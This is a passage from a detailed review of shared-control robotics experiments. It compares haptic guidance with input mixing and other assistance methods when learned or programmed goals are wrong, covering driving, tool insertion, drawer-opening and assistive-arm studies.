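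With the well-aligned value function, input mixing saved operators effort on the easy road and helped them stay on the road better on the hard one, yet they showed no significant preference for it in either case. On the hard road, they even felt more in control with haptic guidance. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real preference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

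On the easy road with the right function, operators felt about as much in control with input mixing as with haptic guidance. Scobee suspects that the help in this case matched what operators wanted so closely that they didn't notice it, an effect the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa had reported earlier.

### Why a small error could cost so much

The 22.5° limit on the software's choice of heading may be one reason input mixing performed poorly with a misaligned function. This explanation follows from the rule for choosing a heading if the learned value rises steadily toward a single best heading, but Scobee doesn't propose it and the experiment didn't test it.

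Suppose the operator wants to drive straight ahead, at 0°, while the learned function rates a heading 5° to the right as best. If the operator points the handle straight ahead, the software can choose anything from 22.5° left to 22.5° right, so it picks 5° right. An operator who sees the vehicle drift to the right will turn the handle a little to the left. At 5° left, the software can choose anything from 27.5° left to 17.5° right. That range still includes 5° right, as do the ranges at 10° and 15° left, so the vehicle's heading doesn't change at any of these handle positions.

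The vehicle starts to respond only when the handle is more than 17.5° to the left, because the software can then no longer choose a heading of 5° right. Beyond that point, it picks the rightmost heading available, 22.5° to the right of the handle, so the operator has to hold the handle 22.5° to the left to drive straight.

The same calculation for a 1° error gives the same answer, since the rightmost available heading is 0° only when the handle is at 22.5° left. Under haptic guidance, the vehicle always goes where the handle points, and the operator only has to resist a spring whose pull grows with the error:

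| Error in the learned heading | Vehicle's heading under input mixing if the operator doesn't correct | Handle position needed to drive straight under input mixing | Torque needed to drive straight under haptic guidance (5° error = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° right | 1° right | 22.5° left | 0.2 |
| 5° right | 5° right | 22.5° left | 1 |
| 20° right | 20° right | 22.5° left | 4 |

In the constant-share blend described earlier, the operator's correction shrinks with the error. That blend would need an assistance share of about 0.82 to require a 22.5° correction for a 5° error, and about 0.96 to require the same correction for a 1° error. Scobee's version of input mixing therefore requires the largest corrections from operators, relative to the error, when the learned goal is nearly right.

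An operator could leave a small error uncorrected. A vehicle heading 1° off course drifts less than 2 metres sideways for every 100 metres it travels, which may not matter on a short or wide stretch of road. At 5° it drifts almost 9 metres over the same distance, and on a narrow road the operator soon has to intervene.

Steering back and forth makes the problem worse. With the learned heading at 5° right, an operator who wants to change course from straight ahead to 10° right has to rotate the handle 55°, from 22.5° left to 32.5° right. Under haptic guidance, the same change takes 10° of rotation.

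This may also explain why the hard road caused so much trouble. Following that road already takes about 90° of wrist rotation. Where the assistance pulls against the turn, the operator would need up to 22.5° more, and some people's wrists may not rotate that far. On the easy road, the same correction brings the total to only about 67.5°.

When the value function is right, the rule helps the operator, who only has to turn the handle to within 22.5° of the correct heading before the software corrects the remaining angle. A 45° turn then needs as little as 22.5° of rotation, which is half as much, and a 90° turn needs 67.5°, which is a quarter less. That fits the finding that input mixing clearly reduced rotation on the easy road but not on the hard one.

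The calculation holds the learned heading fixed, but in a real drive it changes as the vehicle moves. If the vehicle drifts onto ground that the function wrongly treats as road, the pull may then weaken. Interpolated values can also have more than one peak within the software's range, so the vehicle could change course suddenly when the operator moves the handle slightly. Recording handle positions and learned headings during the drives would show how often operators had to oversteer.

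The analysis also gives a reason for the lower sense of control. Turning the handle within a 45° range doesn't change where the vehicle goes. An operator who makes a small, sensible correction gets no response and, unlike with haptic guidance, feels no force that would explain why. *Shared control architectures for vehicle steering* similarly models input mixing and haptic guidance by the channels each leaves open for a driver to monitor the automation.

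### What handle rotation leaves out

Comparing these two methods by total handle rotation can make haptic guidance look easier than it is when the value function is wrong and the operator has to resist. An operator who holds the handle still against a strong spring may get tired but adds nothing to the total. Scobee reports no measurement of how hard participants pushed.

With the right value function, the measure is biased the other way. The handle has to turn for the vehicle to turn, even if the motor does most of the turning, and the total includes that motion. Under input mixing, the vehicle can turn further than the handle does, so some of input mixing's advantage on the easy road comes from how the measure works.

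Scobee describes rotation as a stand-in for cognitive effort, which is harder to justify because someone who waits anxiously to see what the vehicle will do may hardly move the handle. The off-road counts don't have these problems, and they support the main conclusion on their own.

### Limits of the comparison

The experiment has no condition in which people drove without assistance, so it can't show whether misaligned help is worse than none. With the misaligned value function, haptic guidance kept the vehicle on the road better than input mixing did, but a plain handle without assistance might have done better or worse than both. The results for the well-aligned one have the same limitation, since nobody knows how often these participants would have left the road on their own.

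The experiment also doesn't show how performance changes as the error grows. The researchers made one misaligned function for each road, and Scobee doesn't report how many degrees off its preferred headings were. Widening a road in places also produces a particular kind of error, in which the software is too tolerant of driving outside the real road. A function learned from a road that was too narrow might have kept the vehicle too close to the middle, which operators might not have minded.

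The experiment used an unusually strong form of input mixing. Many systems give the software a share well below 1 or raise it only when the software is confident, so a small steering correction by the operator has some immediate effect. The result therefore shows only that haptic guidance worked better with a wrong value function than full-strength input mixing did. The two methods also differed in more than how they delivered help, because haptic guidance had the advantage of looking ahead while input mixing responded to the vehicle's current position. Input mixing has less need to look ahead, though, because it acts on the vehicle instantly.

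The participants were young engineers, and the "expert" was a single researcher. A value function learned from one person reflects that person's habits, so even the well-aligned function may have suited some participants better than others. Its predictions also stayed fixed for the whole drive, however much the operator resisted. Scobee makes the suitably narrow recommendation to use haptic guidance where the software can't update its predictions or has a reasonable chance of being wrong.

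### Later experiments

There seems to be no published replication. The closest successor, Moon and Seo's *Optimal Action-based or User Prediction-based Haptic Guidance* (2021), studies virtual air hockey and criticises the 2018 paper for relying on data from very few operators. Moon and Seo instead trained software to find the best move by having it play 100 generations of games against itself. A second program, trained on recordings of nine people, predicted what a player was about to do. Either program, or a combination of the two, could push the player's hand through a haptic device.

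Twenty people played against a computer opponent, with each kind of guidance and with none. All three kinds raised their win rates above the unassisted level, with no significant difference among the three. But players rated playing without guidance as more natural and easier to control than playing with guidance toward the best move (p < 0.001 for both). They also rated guidance toward their own predicted move as more natural, controllable and comfortable than guidance toward the best move. Four players said the best-move guidance sometimes didn't fit their intention. Another player wanted to wait when the puck was on the opponent's side, but the guidance kept moving side to side to follow it.

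That supplies the unassisted comparison missing from the driving study. It shows that help can improve people's results even when it conflicts with what they mean to do and weakens their sense of control. But the software had the right goal, which was to win, and differed from the players only in how to pursue it. A value function that sends a vehicle off the road is wrong about the task, so the gain in win rate is little evidence about that case.

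Moon and Seo also compared a roughly fitting model with a better fitting one, which is closer to Scobee's comparison. In one condition, the program that predicted players' moves used a general model of how people play. In another, it adjusted to the individual player after a single practice game. Players found the adjusted haptic guidance more helpful (p = 0.041) and felt more able to control the paddle (p = 0.028), but their win rates didn't rise significantly. When the software also pushed less whenever its prediction was uncertain, win rates rose significantly compared with the general model (p = 0.009), and ratings of naturalness and comfort also rose.

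Their combined guidance averages the push toward the best move and the push toward the predicted move, then, as a safeguard, scales the result by how well the two agree. It keeps all of the force when the pushes point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and none when they are opposite. Compared with plain averaging, this scaling reduced the conflict between player and device without measurably worsening the other measures. In Scobee's task, a similar rule could weaken the guidance on the widened stretches, where a prediction of the operator's steering would differ from the learned optimum. It would not help if the operator had already begun to follow the guidance off the road, because the prediction would then agree with the learned optimum.

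*Programming by Demonstration for Shared Control with an Application in Teleoperation (2018)* also used both haptic guidance and a form of input mixing, with automation learned from demonstrations. Users said they preferred the learned assistance, but it didn't make them faster. The driving study found nearly the reverse when the value function was right, since input mixing improved performance but users didn't prefer it. One difference is that the teleoperation software adjusted its level of help during the task, based on its own confidence and the operator's.

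*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of dividing control between a driver and automation, including two baselines in which one of them drove alone. Under fault conditions, drivers who shared control hit fewer obstacles than either the person or the automation driving alone. This is encouraging for imperfect automation in general, but a fault is usually more obvious than a value function that is slightly wrong on a few stretches of road.

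More recent experiments often include an unassisted condition, but they tend to vary the method of assistance rather than the quality of the learned goal. In *SAPS (2026)*, 14 people controlled a robot arm by teleoperation alone and with three ways of combining their commands with those of a pretrained robot model. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control (2026)* compared manual driving, haptic guidance and traded control in a simulator where participants repeatedly overtook other cars against oncoming traffic. The automation's pre-recorded path could conflict with when a driver wanted to overtake, but both kinds of automation used the same path.

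*Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation (2026)* compared several force models, including a damped spring, with unguided control. No model was best overall in completion time, distance from obstacles and reported workload, and the best choice depended on the task and the surroundings. The damped spring seemed better suited to tight manoeuvres, such as surgery near delicate tissue. The advantage Scobee found for haptic guidance may therefore depend partly on how well a spring suits a narrow road.

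*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a drone-flying system that learns from operators how it should push. The software computes the safe command closest to the pilot's and turns the difference into a force the pilot feels, while the drone continues to follow the pilot. After a flight, the pilot watches a replay and marks the force they would have preferred at a few moments. The software fills in the moments between and adjusts two settings, which control how strongly it responds to a nearby obstacle and to the speed of approach. In simulation and on hardware, this brought the forces closer to those operators had asked for. The method corrects the timing and strength of the help but takes the location of the danger as given, so if the software had an obstacle in the wrong place, it would still push in the wrong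 place.

Scobee suggested combining the two methods, with stronger haptic guidance when the software's estimate of the operator's intent is uncertain and stronger input mixing when confidence is high. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* tests a similar idea. In it, people pick up stationery with a robot arm that blends its commands with theirs and signals its intentions through its own motion. But confidence would have been a poor guide for the misaligned functions in the driving study, because the expert drove the widened roads as competently as the original ones and nothing in those recordings would have indicated that the real road was narrower.

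## Experiments with guidance forces displaced by a known distance

The driving experiment with learned value functions did not establish how large the errors were or how well people would have driven without help. Error size and unaided performance are both known in other experiments, where researchers programmed the guidance by hand and then moved it off target by a chosen distance. These systems did not learn their goals, so the experiments can't show which errors a learning program will make. But an operator feels only a pull toward some position, and the pull is the same whether a programmer or a learning program chose that position.

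### Inserting a tool into a tube

Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, studied remote maintenance for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Radiation keeps people away from many of its parts, so operators work through robot arms. The guidance operators receive depends on a model of where everything is. When an arm carries a nine-ton segment of the reactor, it can bend 80 mm away from where a simple model places it. Even a model that updates in real time can be about 5 mm off.

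Fourteen people used a motorized handle to steer a simulated gripper that held a 1.8 kg welding tool. They carried the tool to a tube, brought it into contact and lined it up, slid it 14 cm inside, and turned it 90°. The tube's inner diameter was 30 mm, which left the tool 0.1 mm of clearance. The guidance pulled the handle toward a programmed path like a spring, with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre near the tube. The researchers either placed this path correctly or shifted it up or down by 7.5 or 17.5 mm. The smaller shift is half the tube's inner radius, and the larger one puts the path inside the tube's wall.

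Each person made seven attempts with each of the five paths, in random order, and seven without guidance. They then repeated all of this with a second setting of the device, which passed on contact forces less faithfully. Participants knew that the guidance could be inaccurate, but not by how much. Their only camera pointed straight down, so they couldn't see a vertical error and had to feel it.

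The task took about 12 seconds with accurate guidance. Averaged over both device settings, a path 17.5 mm too low added 9.25 seconds, an increase of more than three-quarters. A path 7.5 mm too low added 2.50 seconds, and one 17.5 mm too high added 3.58 seconds (p ≤ 0.002 for all three). A path 7.5 mm too high made no measurable difference (p = 0.894).

### Misplaced guidance compared with none

Those figures show what an error costs, but an operator deciding whether to switch the guidance off needs a comparison with no guidance. The 2015 paper includes an unguided condition but doesn't test misplaced guidance against it. Van Oosterhout (2012), in *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*, does. This is a master's thesis that appears to report the same experiment, since the times for the four phases in the 2015 paper add up to the thesis's totals.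 These are its results for the better device setting, with p-values for the difference from no guidance:

| Guidance | Total time | Time spent on insertion | Hand rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 s | 5.1 s | 273° |
| Accurate | 10.9 s (p < 0.001) | 3.0 s | 186° (p < 0.001) |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 s (p < 0.001) | 4.0 s | 192° (p < 0.001) |
| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 s (p = 0.059) | 5.6 s | 224° (p = 0.002) |
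| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 s (p = 0.140) | 5.5 s | 221° (p = 0.008) |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 s (p = 0.013) | 10.2 s | 330° (p = 0.108) |

Guidance with a small error was therefore at least as good as no guidance, while guidance with a large downward error was worse. Linear interpolation between the two downward errors gives a break-even point, where guidance neither helps nor harms, of about 11 mm. The estimate for the poorer device setting is almost the same. Each estimate is based on only two error sizes and applies only to this tube and spring. For upward errors, the break-even point seems to be beyond 17.5 mm.

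Time and effort didn't always change together. With a path 17.5 mm too high, people were not reliably faster than without guidance, but they turned their hands about a fifth less. As in the driving experiment, this measure of effort leaves out how hard people push. By the spring formula given earlier, holding the handle on the true path takes 2.25 newtons against a 7.5 mm error and 5.25 newtons against a 17.5 mm error, which is like holding up about 230 grams or 540 grams. Most people can do that easily for ten seconds, but it could become tiring over a working day.

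Van Oosterhout concludes that guidance with small errors still improves performance and reduces effort. This conclusion is based on upward and downward errors considered together, on the grounds that real errors go both ways and that engineers can tune out a constant one. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but a misspecified goal has a constant error that its designers may not know about. An operator whose guidance is always 7.5 mm too low gets the smaller benefit on every attempt, which is about 2 seconds and statistically uncertain.

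*Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies* (2013), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that guidance with 7.5 mm errors was better than no guidance. Its task was nearly identical, with the same tube width and clearance, so it adds little independent support.

### Where the harm arose

Most of the extra time came from sliding the tool into the tube. When the guidance path was 17.5 mm too low, people took 9.25 seconds longer than with accurate guidance, and insertion accounted for 7.27 of those seconds. It accounted for 2.43 of the 2.50 extra seconds when the path was 7.5 mm too low, and 3.08 of the 3.58 when it was 17.5 mm too high. The errors had no significant effect on how long people took to carry the tool to the tube or to line it up.

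Even the worst guidance helped before insertion. With the better device setting and a path 17.5 mm too low, people took 8.6 seconds to reach the tube and line up the tool, compared with 10.1 seconds without guidance. They then took twice as long as unguided operators to push the tool in. If the guidance had switched off at the tube's entrance and insertion had taken as long as it did without guidance, the whole task would have taken about 14.3 seconds, less than with no guidance. Nobody tested this, and suddenly losing guidance might disturb the operator.

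Insertion was vulnerable because the tool could jam. With 0.1 mm of clearance, the tool slides in only if the operator pushes it almost straight, and misplaced guidance pulls it sideways against the tube. In open space the tool has nothing to jam against, so a path that is 17.5 mm too low does little harm.

Jamming may also explain why downward errors were worse. The gripper held the tool below the centre line of its tip, so a downward pull made jamming more likely and an upward pull made it less likely. Van Oosterhout expects upward and downward errors to have more similar effects when the gripper holds the tool in line with its tip.

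However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error's direction, because errors of the same size produced different forces. In a pilot study, several operators rested their arms on the guidance, which carried about half the arm's weight. To stop this from dragging the tool down, the researchers added an upward force of up to 9 newtons whenever the tool was below the path. When the path was too high, a tool in the tube was always below it, so the total upward force could reach 14.25 newtons for the larger error, compared with 5.25 newtons downward when the path was too low by the same distance. The weaker downward force did more harm, which fits the jamming explanation. Van Oosterhout and colleagues also suspect that the added force caused some of the jamming when the path was too high.

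### Why better force feedback did not help

The researchers expected people to cope better with misplaced guidance if they could feel the tube more clearly, but found no evidence that the better device setting reduced the harm from errors (p = 0.544). With the path 17.5 mm too low, insertion took 10.2 seconds with the better setting and 10.3 seconds with the poorer one. Without guidance, however, the better setting shortened the contact and alignment phase from 9.7 seconds to 5.8.

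One explanation they give is that operators feel the forces from the guidance and the tube through the same handle, so they can't easily tell them apart. When the tool jammed, some operators seemed confused about the state of the task. With the largest downward error and the poorer setting, operators couldn't always tell whether the tool was inside the tube or underneath it.

The stiffness of the device may also have mattered. The better setting linked the handle to the tool with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, compared with 300 for the poorer one, so it passed on more of the misplaced pull. If an operator let the handle follow the guidance, an error of 17.5 mm would press the tool against the tube with about 4.6 newtons under the better setting and 2.6 newtons under the poorer one. This stronger push could have cancelled out the benefit of clearer feedback. Consistent with this,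 unguided insertion was faster with the poorer setting, taking 3.1 seconds instead of 5.1, which the paper attributes to its lower stiffness.

The participants' ratings are less informative about individual errors, because each person rated a whole block of guided attempts that mixed all five paths. On NASA's workload questionnaire (0 to 100), they gave the mixed guidance an average of 34 and unguided work 39 with the better device setting (p = 0.060). With the poorer setting, the averages were 41 and 40. Nine of the 14 participants thought the mixed guidance made them faster with the better setting, and the mean time over the five paths was in fact shorter, at 14.0 seconds compared with 15.8 seconds without guidance. But four people reported a higher workload with guidance under both settings.

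### Forces that point the wrong way but vanish at the target

Misplaced guidance keeps pulling after the operator has reached the right position. Guidance can also push the wrong way during the movement but disappear at the true target. *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* (Mugge, Kuling and colleagues, 2016) compared forces directed toward the target with forces rotated by 90° or 180°. All the forces grew with distance from the target, up to 5 newtons, and fell to zero when the hand reached it. In principle, a person could locate the target equally well from any of them.

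Ten people first reached for a target while a cursor showed the position of their hand, and then repeated the movement without the cursor. With the cursor, they were equally accurate under every kind of force and with no force, although forces toward the target made them faster. Without the cursor, only forces toward the target made them more accurate than no force did, even though the researchers had also explained the turned forces and let people practise with them.

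People could overcome a misdirected force when they could see the result and the force faded as they arrived. In the tube experiment, however, the camera hid the error and the pull continued during insertion. A learned goal that leads to the right cup by an awkward route may therefore do less harm than one that ends slightly to the side of the cup, as long as nothing blocks the route.

### More tolerant guidance

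Besides softening the spring, designers can make guidance more tolerant by applying no force until the operator strays a set distance from the guided path. *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* tested such a "guiding tube", with a radius of 8 cm, alongside a spring of 600 newtons per metre. If the guided path were 17.5 mm off, an operator on the true path would have to resist 10.5 newtons from the spring and nothing from the tube. The tube suits a task such as photographing plants, the task in that study, but would not help an operator line up a tool with 0.1 mm of clearance.

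The same study is one of the few from 2025 and 2026 to include both deliberately poor guidance and an unguided condition. In two of its six scenarios, the guidance ignored obstacles on the shelf. This error is harder to measure in millimetres than a displaced path, and the study didn't vary the size of the error in steps, so it isn't designed to show how large an error must be before guidance does harm instead of helping.

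Surgical robots have a similar problem, because anatomy varies between patients. Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, warn that guidance based on an inaccurate model can degrade performance, citing the 2015 tube experiment. In their own simulated task, people tried to guide a surgical instrument along a wire without touching the wire. Simple spring-like guidance reduced contacts and completion time compared with unassisted control. But the researchers didn't displace the guidance, so they didn't test how an inaccurate model affects performance.

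### Sharing control or handing it over

A designer who expects errors could let the machine work alone and have the operator take over when it fails. *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks* (Hofland, 2018) compared this approach, called traded control, with haptic guidance. Twelve people used a simulated care robot to open a drawer. In half of the assisted trials, the software's estimate of the drawer's position was off by 4 cm in one of several directions. This error is realistic for a household robot, whose sensors can be off by up to about 5 cm, and it was large enough to make the automation fail unless someone intervened.

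Under traded control, the robot moved by itself until the operator pressed the space bar, and the operator then finished the task without guidance. Under shared control, a weak spring of 100 newtons per metre pulled the operator's hand toward the software's path throughout the task, so a 4 cm error produced a pull of up to 4 newtons. Hofland chose this stiffness because people in a pilot study fought stiffer guidance.

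| Method | Time with an accurate position | Time with a 4 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 6.71 s | 6.71 s (software not used) |
| Haptic guidance | 4.78 s | 6.22 s |
| Traded control | 4.76 s | 9.31 s |

When the position was accurate, haptic guidance was faster than working alone (p = 0.024). An error in the position removed most of this advantage, leaving no significant difference from working alone (p = 0.64). Traded control was slower than haptic guidance when there was an error (p = 0.014). It also seemed slower than working alone, though not significantly (p = 0.073).

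Under traded control, operators were slow to notice that the robot had run into something. When there was an error, the gripper touched the tabletop for 1.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.35 seconds under haptic guidance and 0.29 seconds when operators worked alone. Hofland attributes the delay to people being less aware of the situation when they are only watching. Under haptic guidance, operators were already moving the arm and could correct its path earlier.

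When the software was right, the largest collision force as the gripper closed in on the handle was about 20 newtons with traded control, compared with more than 60 with the other two methods. A robot that rarely makes mistakes might therefore do better with traded control, particularly around fragile objects. If the times in the table stayed the same, traded control would be faster on average than working alone as long as fewer than about 43% of trials contained an error. But the times might change, because participants met an error in every second trial and so had good reason to watch closely. Hofland expects people to react more slowly when errors are rarer.

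The experiment tested only one error size, 4 cm, which is more than twice the largest error in the tube experiment. The guidance was probably still harmless because its spring was only a third as stiff and because a drawer handle leaves more room than a tube with 0.1 mm of clearance. The size of an error therefore means little without the stiffness of the guidance and the precision the task requires.

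### A simulated driver in conflict with steering assistance

The load on an operator's joints is difficult to measure, so Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) simulated the driver too in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*. Their model driver has arms and hands that hold a steering wheel. They adjusted the model to match measurements of how people respond, when tense and when relaxed, to a wheel turning in their hands. The simulated driver overtakes another car while a motor also turns the wheel, with a torque of up to 5 newton-metres.

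The simulation covers two kinds of conflict. In one, the driver tries to overtake while the assistance steers to keep the car in its lane. In the other, both steer to overtake, but the assistance does so more aggressively. The researchers measured how far the car strayed from a recorded overtaking path and how much the torque at the driver's shoulder departed from its usual level, added up over the manoeuvre.

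When the driver and the assistance disagreed about whether to overtake, the car strayed by as much as 0.64 m, and a tense driver's shoulder load was 119, compared with 27 without assistance. When they disagreed only about how to overtake, the tense driver's car strayed by at most 0.19 m, less than the 0.25 m without assistance, but the shoulder load was 45, still higher than without assistance. When the assistance fully agreed with the driver, the load was 15.

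Slightly wrong assistance could thus improve the car's path while making the driver work harder. The improvement was partly to be expected, because the researchers scored the car against the same recorded path that the driver and the aggressive assistance both aimed for. The aggressive assistance corrected deviations more strongly, so it was bound to score well. The extra effort was also less clear at the elbow, where the tense driver's load was lower than without assistance. The simulated driver never gives in, learns or changes its grip, so the simulation shows what forces a conflict can produce but not how a person would respond to them.

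### Guidance that fits the operator's perception

In the experiments above, accurate guidance leads to an object's actual position, but operators act on where they perceive it to be. When people move an unseen hand to a point they can see, they often miss by several centimetres. The error differs between people but stays much the same for each person for at least a month. Remote operators often can't see their own hands next to the object, so they can't correct this error in the usual way.

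*Correcting for Visuo-Haptic Biases in 3D Haptic Guidance* (van Beek, Kuling and colleagues, 2016) tested whether guidance should take this bias into account. Eleven people moved a hidden handle to small cubes that appeared in front of them. The computer first measured each person's bias by moving the image of the cube after every attempt. It moved the image in the direction opposite to the miss, by 40% of the distance, until the hand ended up close to the intended position. The final images were on average 9.3 cm from the intended positions.

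The participants then worked under three conditions. When guidance was present, it always pulled toward the intended position with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre and a force of at most 3.5 newtons.

| Image of the cube | Guidance | Average distance from the intended position | Volume over which attempts scattered | Force remaining when people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to fit the person | None | 3.3 cm | 284 cm³ | None |
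| Shifted to fit the person | Yes | 3.1 cm | 135 cm³ | 1.2 N |
| In its true place | Yes | 5.8 cm | 159 cm³ | 2.1 N |

Guidance made people more consistent, but it brought them closest to the intended position when the image matched their perception. With the image in its true place, the guidance was physically correct, yet people still stopped 5.8 cm away and tolerated a push of 2.1 newtons. The researchers had told them that the forces might be wrong close to the target, which probably made the forces easier to ignore. The experiment had no unguided condition with the image in its true place, but the 9.3 cm bias suggests that people would have missed by more without guidance, so physically correct guidance probably still helped.

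That guidance was well-aligned by the definition used so far, because it fitted the real task, but it was misaligned from the operators' point of view, because it pulled them away from where they believed the target was. When the operator's perception of the task differs from the physical task, a machine goal that matches one will conflict with the other.

An earlier experiment by the same group left the image in place and moved the guidance to match each person's bias. As van Beek and colleagues explain, people who follow such guidance end up at the biased position instead of the original target. The conflict shrinks because the guidance now includes the person's error. A program that learns its goal from demonstrations could reproduce such an error by accident. If the demonstrator's hand consistently stops 3 cm beyond the target, the program may learn to aim there, and its guidance would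 feel right to that demonstrator while leading to the wrong place. Shifting the image avoids this because it aligns the operator's perception with the physical target, but it works only when the operator sees the task through a display.

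## Experiments with robot arms that pursue the wrong goal or lack the right one

Guidance that misses by a known distance is still aimed at the object the operator wants, but a robot arm that has to infer its target can reach for a different object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, compared strong and weak help when the software had the right target and when it had the wrong one.

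A camera tracked the operator's body, and the arm of a robot called HERB copied the operator's arm. Two objects stood on a table, and the operator always had to grasp the farther one. In half of the trials, the researchers gave the software the right target. In the other half, the software treated whichever object was closest to where the operator was steering the hand as the target, so it began with the wrong object and switched only once the operator had steered closer to the right one. The task was easy when the target was within comfortable reach and hard when it was at the limit of what the tracking system allowed.

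The software blended its command with the operator's and set the assistance share from a simple measure of confidence:

confidence = 1 − d/D, or 0 if d is greater than D

Here d is the distance from the operator's hand position to the predicted object, and D is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. Weak help, which the paper calls "timid", grew with confidence up to a ceiling, so the operator always kept some control. Strong help, which it calls "aggressive", took control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

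Eight students tried both kinds of help on all four kinds of task. A task took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and strong help added 19.4 seconds. That last average hides a large difference between right and wrong predictions:

| Task and prediction | Faster help | Preferred help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | About the same | Opinions split |
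| Hard, right | Strong, for every participant | Strong |
| Easy, wrong | Weak | Weak |
| Hard, wrong | Weak | Weak |

Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that strong help is faster overall if the software is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. If that figure comes from the same averages, strong help saved about 9 seconds when the prediction was right and added about 48 seconds when it was wrong. Both numbers are rough because the study had eight participants. They also apply to only one kind of error, which lasted until the operator had steered close enough to the right object.

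### How much help people want

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer automation or manual control. You and Hauser found that people moving a simulated robot through a complicated space preferred to click on the destination and leave the rest to the software. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control when grasping objects with an assistive arm. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the disagreement to task difficulty. Automation saved a lot of time in the first study and almost none in the second.

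Their own results fit this explanation. When the prediction was right, everyone wanted strong help on the hard task, but some people chose weak help on the easy one because they felt more in control, even though it was slightly slower. But the explanation was made after the fact, and the two earlier studies also differed in equipment and participants.

Preferences mostly followed the time saved (a correlation of 0.66), but some people had much stronger preferences than the difference in time would suggest. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's shorter account of the study, reports that some participants said they no longer trusted the strong help after seeing the robot go for the wrong object. Others never noticed that the strong help had taken over. They followed the robot's motion with their own arm and thought it matched what they wanted very well.

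Operators are more likely to notice and react when the arm pursues the wrong object than when the error is subtler. When HERB's arm set off toward the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which lowered the software's confidence and gave them back control.

### The right goal pursued in the wrong way

Two experiments by Javdani and colleagues test the role of difficulty more directly by comparing the same two methods of assistance on an easier and a harder task. The easier task is the grasping test with the canteen, block and cup, first reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015). One method blended the operator's command with help toward the most likely object, as Dragan and Srinivasa had done. The other helped with all the objects at once.

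The second method uses the probability-weighted value functions described earlier. Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, the block is equally far ahead and to the right, and both are equally likely to be the goal. The sideways parts of the assistance toward each object cancel, so the arm moves straight ahead, which helps it reach either one.

This method made people faster but left them feeling less in control. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer help with all objects), the average answer was 2.9. With ten participants, the difference from a neutral 4 wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

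The recordings suggest why. One participant who liked the method let the arm do most of the work and gave just enough input to direct it to the right object. The participant who at times opposed even the help calculated for the true object preferred blending. Better prediction alone would not have removed that conflict, and Javdani and colleagues conclude that the arm was probably following a different strategy from the person's. This participant still finished faster with the help they sometimes opposed than with blending, so faster completion is poor evidence that the software has learned how someone wants a task done.

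For the harder task, spearing a bite of food, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed results from 22. They compared the two methods with the joystick alone and with full automation. Participants liked the help with all bites more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although it again made them feel less in control. They also speared the bite they wanted more often with it than with blending (p = 0.0498) or the joystick alone (p = 0.021).

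The hardest part was turning the fork to point downward at the start. Every bite required this turn, so the software could help with it before it had identified which bite the person wanted, while blending left it to the operator. Helping while the goal was uncertain therefore caused little conflict where all the possible goals required the same movement.

The feeding task also had a small, unplanned goal error. The camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrong, and participants tried to shift the fork the last bit of the way. The software wasn't designed to allow this and kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot. Some people managed the correction anyway, which may be why the shared method succeeded slightly more often than full automation, though that difference wasn't significant. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting when users are struggling against the software and reducing the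 help. They don't report how far off the positions were or how many bites people lost as a result.

Participants' comments did not reliably reveal these errors. Of the eight people who missed a bite under full automation, five criticised the algorithm, but when people shared control, they did not blame it for its mistakes, including misalignments. A designer who relied on complaints could therefore miss a slightly wrong goal.

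### When the right goal is missing

In all of these experiments, the software's list included the object the person wanted. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when that object is missing from the list.

Suppose that an operator reaches for a spoon, but the software knows only about a cup and a block. It calculates how probable the operator's movements would be if they wanted each object, and gets 10⁻⁶ for the cup and 10⁻⁹ for the block. To turn these likelihoods into probabilities that add up to one, it divides each by their total (this is called normalising). For the cup, the result is

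10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹) = 0.999

The software now assigns a probability of 99.9% to the cup, even though the cup fits the movements badly. If the spoon had been on the list with a likelihood of 10⁻², the cup's probability would have been about 0.01%.

Setting a minimum likelihood doesn't solve the problem, because likelihoods shrink as a movement gets longer. If each of 20 joystick readings has a probability of 0.5 under the correct goal, their joint probability is also about 10⁻⁶. A likelihood that low can indicate a bad fit over a short movement but a good fit over a long one.

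Zurek and colleagues demonstrated the failure by steering a simulated arm along the best path to a goal that wasn't on its list. The probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A system that sets its assistance share from that probability would have taken all control away from the operator.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

Their alternative, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), checks how well the likeliest goal explains the operator's movements, and not only whether it explains them better than the other goals do. It starts with the extra cost of the operator's path, which the paper calls suboptimality:

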